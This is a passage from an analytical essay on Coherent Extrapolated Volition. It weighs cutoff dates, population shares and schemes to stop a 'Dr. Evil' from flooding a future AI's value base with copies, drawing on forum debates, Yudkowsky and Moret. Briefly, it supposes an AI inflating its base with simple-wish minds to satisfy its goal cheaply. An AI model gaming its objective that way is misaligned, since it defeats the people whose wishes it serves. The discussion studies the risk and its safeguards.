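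Deterrence is an uncomfortable reason to exclude people who did nothing wrong. A child born in 2030 would lose her place because of what Dr. Evil might do with his scanner. Excluding her is easier to defend if there is no practical way to exclude only his copies.

### Which regions does each date favour?

The organisers can't avoid the commenter's point about earlier growth entirely. Regional shares of the world's population, which come from UN estimates, have changed a great deal since 1900:

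| Region | 1900 | 1950 | 2000 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8% | 9% | 13% | 19% |
| Asia | 57% | 55% | 61% | 59% |
| Europe | 25% | 22% | 12% | 9% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4% | 7% | 8% | 8% |
| Northern America | 5% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Oceania | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Europe's share of the base is largest with a 1900 cutoff, Asia's with a 2000 cutoff, and Africa's with a 2025 cutoff. Nobody from a 1900 base is still alive, but someone who wanted to restore that year's regional balance might weight living people by region. Each European would then count as much as about six Africans, and it would be hard to persuade Africans that this was fairer than counting everybody equally.

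An earlier date would still give a population shaped by violence. By 1900, slave ships had carried about 12.5 million captives away from Africa, and conquest and disease had killed most of the original population of the Americas. Jews made up about 0.7% of the world's population in 1939 and make up about 0.2% today, mainly because of the Holocaust and population growth in the rest of the world. To include the people murdered, the organisers would have to extrapolate the dead, and they would have to guess about the children those people never had. South Africa's negotiators accepted a similar limit when they chose 1913 as the cutoff for land claims, which left the settlers' earlier gains in place.

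A cutoff date also affects religious groups unequally, not just regions. The Amish, a Christian group in North America known for large families, have roughly doubled in number every 20 years, so a 2004 cutoff would leave out about half of them. No date treats groups with high and low birth rates alike, and people tend to find good arguments for the rule that favours their own group. In a hypothetical example from a comment on the Arbital page, Evelyn, who has many children, argues that the AI should give weight to the people who would have existed in future generations.

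The proportions of people from different places matter less if they would all want the same things after extrapolation. Nigerians and Norwegians might all object to an AI that turned them into paperclips, so changing their proportions would make no difference. But the proportions could decide a question people still disagreed on, such as how much protection to give animals.

A cutoff date can be free of tampering even if it isn't neutral. An election uses the list of voters as it stands on a particular day, and past famines, wars and migrations have affected who is on it. Voters can accept the list as fair if nobody has padded it and officials didn't choose the day to help a party. An AI's cutoff could meet the same standard if nobody had changed the population to exploit the rule and the organisers hadn't picked the date to favour a group.

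The organisers would find it harder to prove they had met the second condition, because anybody can look up the regional shares. If they chose 1950, Africans could reasonably suspect them of wanting more weight for Europe, whatever reason they gave. The suspicion would be weaker if they could choose only among recent years. Africa's share has risen by only about a fifth of a percentage point a year since 2000, so moving the date by five years would change it by about one point, compared with ten points for choosing 1950 instead of 2025.

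## Could the base be fixed first and widened later?

Children born after the cutoff would have a weaker complaint if their exclusion were only temporary. Blueberry suggested a way to widen the base later in a 2010 comment on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*. The AI would start with a base that nobody could have inflated, such as people born before 2005. It would then work out whether the extrapolated versions of those people wanted to add anyone else, and repeat the process with the larger base.

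Blueberry's reason is that a first round that is too strict is easier to correct than one that is too loose. If it leaves out people who belong, such as those conceived through IVF, the members can admit them in the next round. But if it lets in ten trillion manufactured humans, they will outnumber everyone else by more than a thousand to one and vote down any attempt to remove them. Blueberry therefore thought a strict first round had no downside.

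Yudkowsky had already described something similar in 2004. The programmers would start with the humans alive at the time and let the majority's extrapolated wishes decide whether to "extend citizenship to chimpanzees" in the next round. He was similarly cautious about the AI's design, because people who start with a joint decision can later choose to give each person an AI that follows only that person's wishes, but people who start with separate AIs have no joint process for changing back. He called this a "one-way hatch" and wanted the starting procedure to avoid steps that nobody could undo.

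### Is a mistaken exclusion easier to correct?

Blueberry's asymmetry depends on the size of the mistake as well as its direction. If the AI wrongly admits a million people, they hold about 0.01% of the weight, and the other members can easily remove them. If it wrongly excludes a million people, admitting them later reduces each member's influence by about 0.01%, so hardly anyone has a selfish reason to object.

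A recent cutoff also makes it easier to admit later-born people, because adding fewer people reduces each existing member's share by less. Suppose the cutoff falls at the end of 2026 and the AI runs in 2045, with 8 billion members and 2.5 billion people excluded. Admitting everyone excluded at full weight would cut each member's share by 24%. If the cutoff fell only a year before the AI ran, the cut would be less than 2%.

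The members might accept a 24% loss, since most of the people outside would be their children and grandchildren. But family ties don't guarantee quick admission, as the case of Alaska's Native corporations shows. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* illustrates the risk of relying on the members' goodwill with a base made up only of men. After enough reflection, the men might care about women's interests as much as their own, but a base that included everybody would clearly be better, because women would not have to depend on how the men's reflection turned out.

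Moret uses this example to argue for including animals, but it applies at least as well to people born later. But it assumes that the wider base is safe. If a woman born in 2030 could be admitted only along with a trillion copies of Dr. Evil, they would outvote her too, and she might be better off if the base included her parents but neither her nor the copies.

It also matters how much agreement the AI requires before it widens the base. Arbital suggests that the AI could add the dead if a supermajority wanted this. If admitting later-born people required three quarters of the weight, members holding slightly more than a quarter could keep all of them out. The organisers could reverse the default and admit later-born people unless a large majority objected. This would protect the children better, but it would also help any copies that the rule did not separately exclude.

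A more serious problem is that the first members might make irreversible decisions before the base is widened. Yudkowsky suggests that whatever system they choose to replace CEV may include a bill of rights that binds all its successors forever, even if people change their minds. With the same power, the first members could make their own membership permanent or divide the galaxies among themselves, which would make a mistaken exclusion as final as a mistaken admission.

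The organisers could reduce this danger by having the AI settle membership before anything else and take only reversible emergency measures until then. But some emergencies require irreversible measures. For instance, the AI might have to decide permanently who may build a superintelligence in order to stop a rival one.

A mistaken admission could also be less final than Blueberry thought if somebody checks the result before the AI acts. Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. A judge who saw Dr. Evil ruling the universe could shut the AI down. But Yudkowsky is wary of giving people today a veto over the future, because even a good future will contain things that horrify them. He thinks most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A Last Judge would probably be better at noticing that Dr. Evil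 had taken over than at judging whether the members had been fair to outsiders.

The asymmetry argument also doesn't settle how small the first base should be. A base of a thousand named people is harder to inflate than a base of 8 billion, and a base of one is harder still. Commenting on the Dr. Evil story, Vladimir_Nesov came close to defending a base of one. He thought an AI working from his mind alone should be able to discover that it ought to study other people's minds, if that would help it understand what he valued. The size of the first base would hardly matter if he was right, but if he was wrong, everyone else would suffer from one man's error, and people would have good reason to fight over who that man was.

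Even a temporary exclusion can do harm if it marks people as inferior. NancyLebovitz feared that leaving out people conceived with medical help, even for one round, would lead to prejudice. That prejudice might then affect whether the members ever admitted them. Blueberry also wanted to leave out the mentally ill at first, and another commenter called the definition of mental illness "a horrible can of worms". A cutoff date is less likely to cause prejudice because it doesn't suggest that anything is wrong with the people it excludes.

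### Letting a small group set the rules

JGWeissman, another commenter under *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, proposed that the AI first extrapolate a small, hand-picked group of moral philosophers and use their wishes to decide how to weight everybody else. When the AI came across Dr. Evil's trillion uploads, it would work out how the philosophers would want to treat them. JGWeissman expected them to choose something like counting the uploads together as one person.

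kodos96 asked who would pick the philosophers, and sarcastically suggested using an even smaller group. JGWeissman answered that the Singularity Institute would do it, since people have to trust somebody and a small group would be building the AI anyway. Moret cites an argument by Baum (2020) that supports part of this reply: an AI can't work out for itself whose views to include, so its designers have to make some choice. kodos96's objection therefore applies to any first stage, including one with a cutoff date. But people can check a date of birth fairly easily, while they have no comparable test for a philosopher's fairness.

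kodos96 also feared that a group with the power to make exceptions would end up controlling the result. If anyone knew how to find people that trustworthy, they could simply let those people choose the AI's goals. JGWeissman replied that the AI would use only the philosophers' honest judgements about fairness, not their preferences about the outcome. Someone who thinks "this would be best for me, but it would be unfair to him" has already separated the two. The method works less well for people who sincerely believe that whatever is best for them is also fair.

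Another commenter, torekp, argued that an AI able to separate people's sense of fairness from their other wishes could ask everybody instead of relying on the philosophers. Torekp expected Dr. Evil's copies to answer honestly that they didn't care about fairness, which would leave them no influence over the rules. Vladimir_Nesov replied in the voice of a copy who honestly believed it was fair for Dr. Evil to rule the universe. A trillion such answers would defeat torekp's plan, so the AI would still have to limit whose judgements it used.

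Arbital's veto for the AI's contributors also gives a small group a special role, but with much less power. The contributors can't adjust anybody's weight, because the AI uses their extrapolated wishes only to check whether they would accept or reject the result as a whole. It ignores any wish to reject a tolerable result in the hope of a better one next time. If the contributors would reject both the main result and the fallback, the AI shuts down safely.

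### Letting present people define who counts as human

Hubinger, who worries about tyrannies of the present, would use the first stage to define "human". The AI would extrapolate present people only to find out which possible minds count as human. It would then run CEV on all of those minds, which could include people who have died, haven't been born yet or never will be. A child born a day after the cutoff would be included. Dr. Evil would gain nothing in the second stage by copying himself, because every possible version of him would already be included.

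Wei Dai objected to extrapolating all possible humans because the AI would need a definition of a human mind, and Dr. Evil could influence that definition. Hubinger's first stage provides a definition, but if that stage counted everyone alive when the AI ran, a trillion Dr. Evils could decide that only minds like theirs were human. The first stage of Hubinger's plan therefore needs a cutoff date as much as ordinary CEV does.

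The second stage has a different weakness. MugaSofer pointed out under the Dr. Evil story that for every possible human mind, another wants exactly the opposite. If the class includes both and weights them equally, their wishes cancel out. Present people would have to exclude some of these minds or weight them differently, and those decisions could determine most of the result. Someone who replied to Hubinger worried that humans from very strange alternative histories would outweigh the people who actually exist.

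Hubinger accepts that the people in an ordinary CEV base might choose this procedure themselves, but he would still fix it in advance so that nobody could gain by changing who is alive. In another reply, the writer argues that this creates a new motive for conflict, since a powerful person or faction that disliked the fixed step might seize control beforehand to change it. The writer would prefer to start with roughly everyone alive at a stated moment and let their extrapolated wishes expand or shrink the group, which is close to Blueberry's plan.

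This is a reasonable objection to fixing more than necessary, but the writer's plan also fixes a starting group, and a faction could fight over that instead. A third reply is that if present people were too selfish to widen the base voluntarily, they would also make hundreds of other bad choices, so forcing them to widen it would achieve little. That seems too pessimistic, because people admitted at the start would have a say in the other choices.

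### How expected admission restarts the race

Suppose Dr. Evil thinks there is a 10% chance that the first base will admit every later-born being, including copies, at full weight. As before, there are 8 billion other people, control is worth $100 trillion and each copy costs $100. For simplicity, the example leaves out ordinary children.

The earlier formula then gives 20 billion copies, which cost him about $2 trillion and would hold 72% of the weight. A 10% chance of that is worth about $7.2 trillion, so he expects to gain $5.1 trillion overall.

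The members might notice the 20 billion copies and refuse to admit any group as large as their own. If Dr. Evil expected this, he would make slightly fewer than 8 billion, for a 10% chance of almost half the weight. The members' caution would reduce his expected gain by less than a fifth. Barring copies works much better, as long as he believes the bar will hold:

| Rule for later admission | Copies he makes | Expected gain |
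|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of admitting everyone | 20 billion | $5.1 trillion |
| The same, but never a group as large as the base | Just under 8 billion | $4.2 trillion |
| The same as the first row, but with a bar on copies that has a 20% chance of failing | 4.6 billion | $0.3 trillion |
| The same, but with less than an 8% chance of failing | None | None |

At $1 per copy instead of $100, Dr. Evil would stop only if he thought the bar had less than a 1 in 1,250 chance of failing.

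The bar could fail if the AI didn't recognise a copy or if the members decided to lift it. A superintelligence would probably be good at recognising close copies. The second failure is harder to rule out, because members who can correct the organisers' mistakes can also admit Dr. Evil's archive. The organisers could prevent this only by denying members the power to lift the bar. That seems worth doing for copies, since a copy shares its original's membership and would still have some say if it were permanently barred from separate membership.

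Without a permanent bar, the members themselves would have to refuse to admit the copies. Scott Alexander's threat to destroy the copies failed because the copies were most of the people whose wishes set the standard. A first-round cutoff avoids this, since copies made after it have no weight in the decision. But once the copies exist, refusing to admit them can no longer deter Dr. Evil from making them, and the members may pity them.

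Dr. Evil could also avoid a bar on copies by building new minds that share his goals but aren't copies of anyone. If these cost $100 each and had a 10% chance of admission, he would again make 20 billion. To prevent this, the bar would have to cover all manufactured minds, including artificial people created for good reasons.

Children remain a much smaller problem, even if a 10% chance of admission persuaded some parents to have more of them.

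### On what terms could later-born beings join?

The members don't have to choose between full membership and nothing. Each set of terms requires the AI to judge something different:

| Terms | What the AI must judge | How someone could exploit them |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | Which beings exist, and which are separate individuals | Creating many beings before the decision |
| Protected interests but no weight | Which beings can be harmed, and what is good for each | Creating beings that need a lot of resources |
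| Full weight, unless someone created the being to gain influence | Why each being exists | Creating beings that also have another use |

Full weight gives later-born beings the most security. Moret would give it to every sentient being as soon as it exists. The AI would always serve the extrapolated wishes of all the beings existing at the time. If one of its actions brought new beings into existence, it would add them to the base before deciding what to do next. If people created digital minds that suffered, for example, those minds' wishes would immediately count against the suffering.

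Moret recognises that the AI itself might then inflate the base. If it tried to satisfy whoever would exist after its next action, it could create enormous numbers of minds with very simple wishes and satisfy those. Moret's version prevents this by letting only existing members decide which minds the AI creates. They would know that newcomers gain full weight, so they would not want the AI to create huge numbers of them.

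This is a good answer for minds the AI creates after it starts, but not for minds Dr. Evil made beforehand, since his archive could be part of the first population the AI serves. A cutoff date could exclude the archive, and Moret's rule could then apply to beings created after the launch. The organisers would still have to decide how to treat everyone who came into existence between the cutoff and the launch. Giving newcomers full weight could also turn members against other people's children, because every birth would reduce the members' own influence.

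Protecting beings without giving them weight removes the motive to create voters, but it could still motivate someone to create beings to claim resources. If every protected being received an equal share of the world's wealth, Dr. Evil's trillion copies would get 99% of it without casting a vote. The AI could guarantee a minimum standard of living instead, though even that might take a lot of resources for a trillion minds. It would also have to decide which minds can be harmed. Moret would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences. A test this generous is much safer for granting protection than for granting weight.

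Protected outsiders would also need to know that the members couldn't withdraw the protection. In Estonia, a parliament that residents without citizenship could not elect took away their local vote. An AI could make the protection permanent, but the organisers would then have to write it themselves. Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into CEV because he thought he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

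The third set of terms excludes only beings that somebody created to gain influence. Motives are often mixed, so the AI could ask more precisely whether the being would exist even if its creator had expected it to have no weight. A couple's fifth child would qualify if they would have had her anyway. The AI would have to work out what people would have done in different circumstances, but it must be able to do that fairly well to carry out CEV at all. This test would still exclude some children because of what their parents wanted.

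The test also lets in some very large groups. The scientist who split himself into trillions of copies to check hypotheses had never heard of CEV, so all his copies would pass. A trillion uploads would also pass if their owner had created them to do profitable work, even if he was delighted that they would also have votes. The AI would therefore need to bar separate membership for copies, whatever the motive for making them, and use the test only for new individuals.

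The organisers could also set different terms for different groups. They could treat children and copies differently, and protect newly designed minds until the members decide whether to admit them. But Dr. Evil could still build such minds, hoping the members would one day give them weight.
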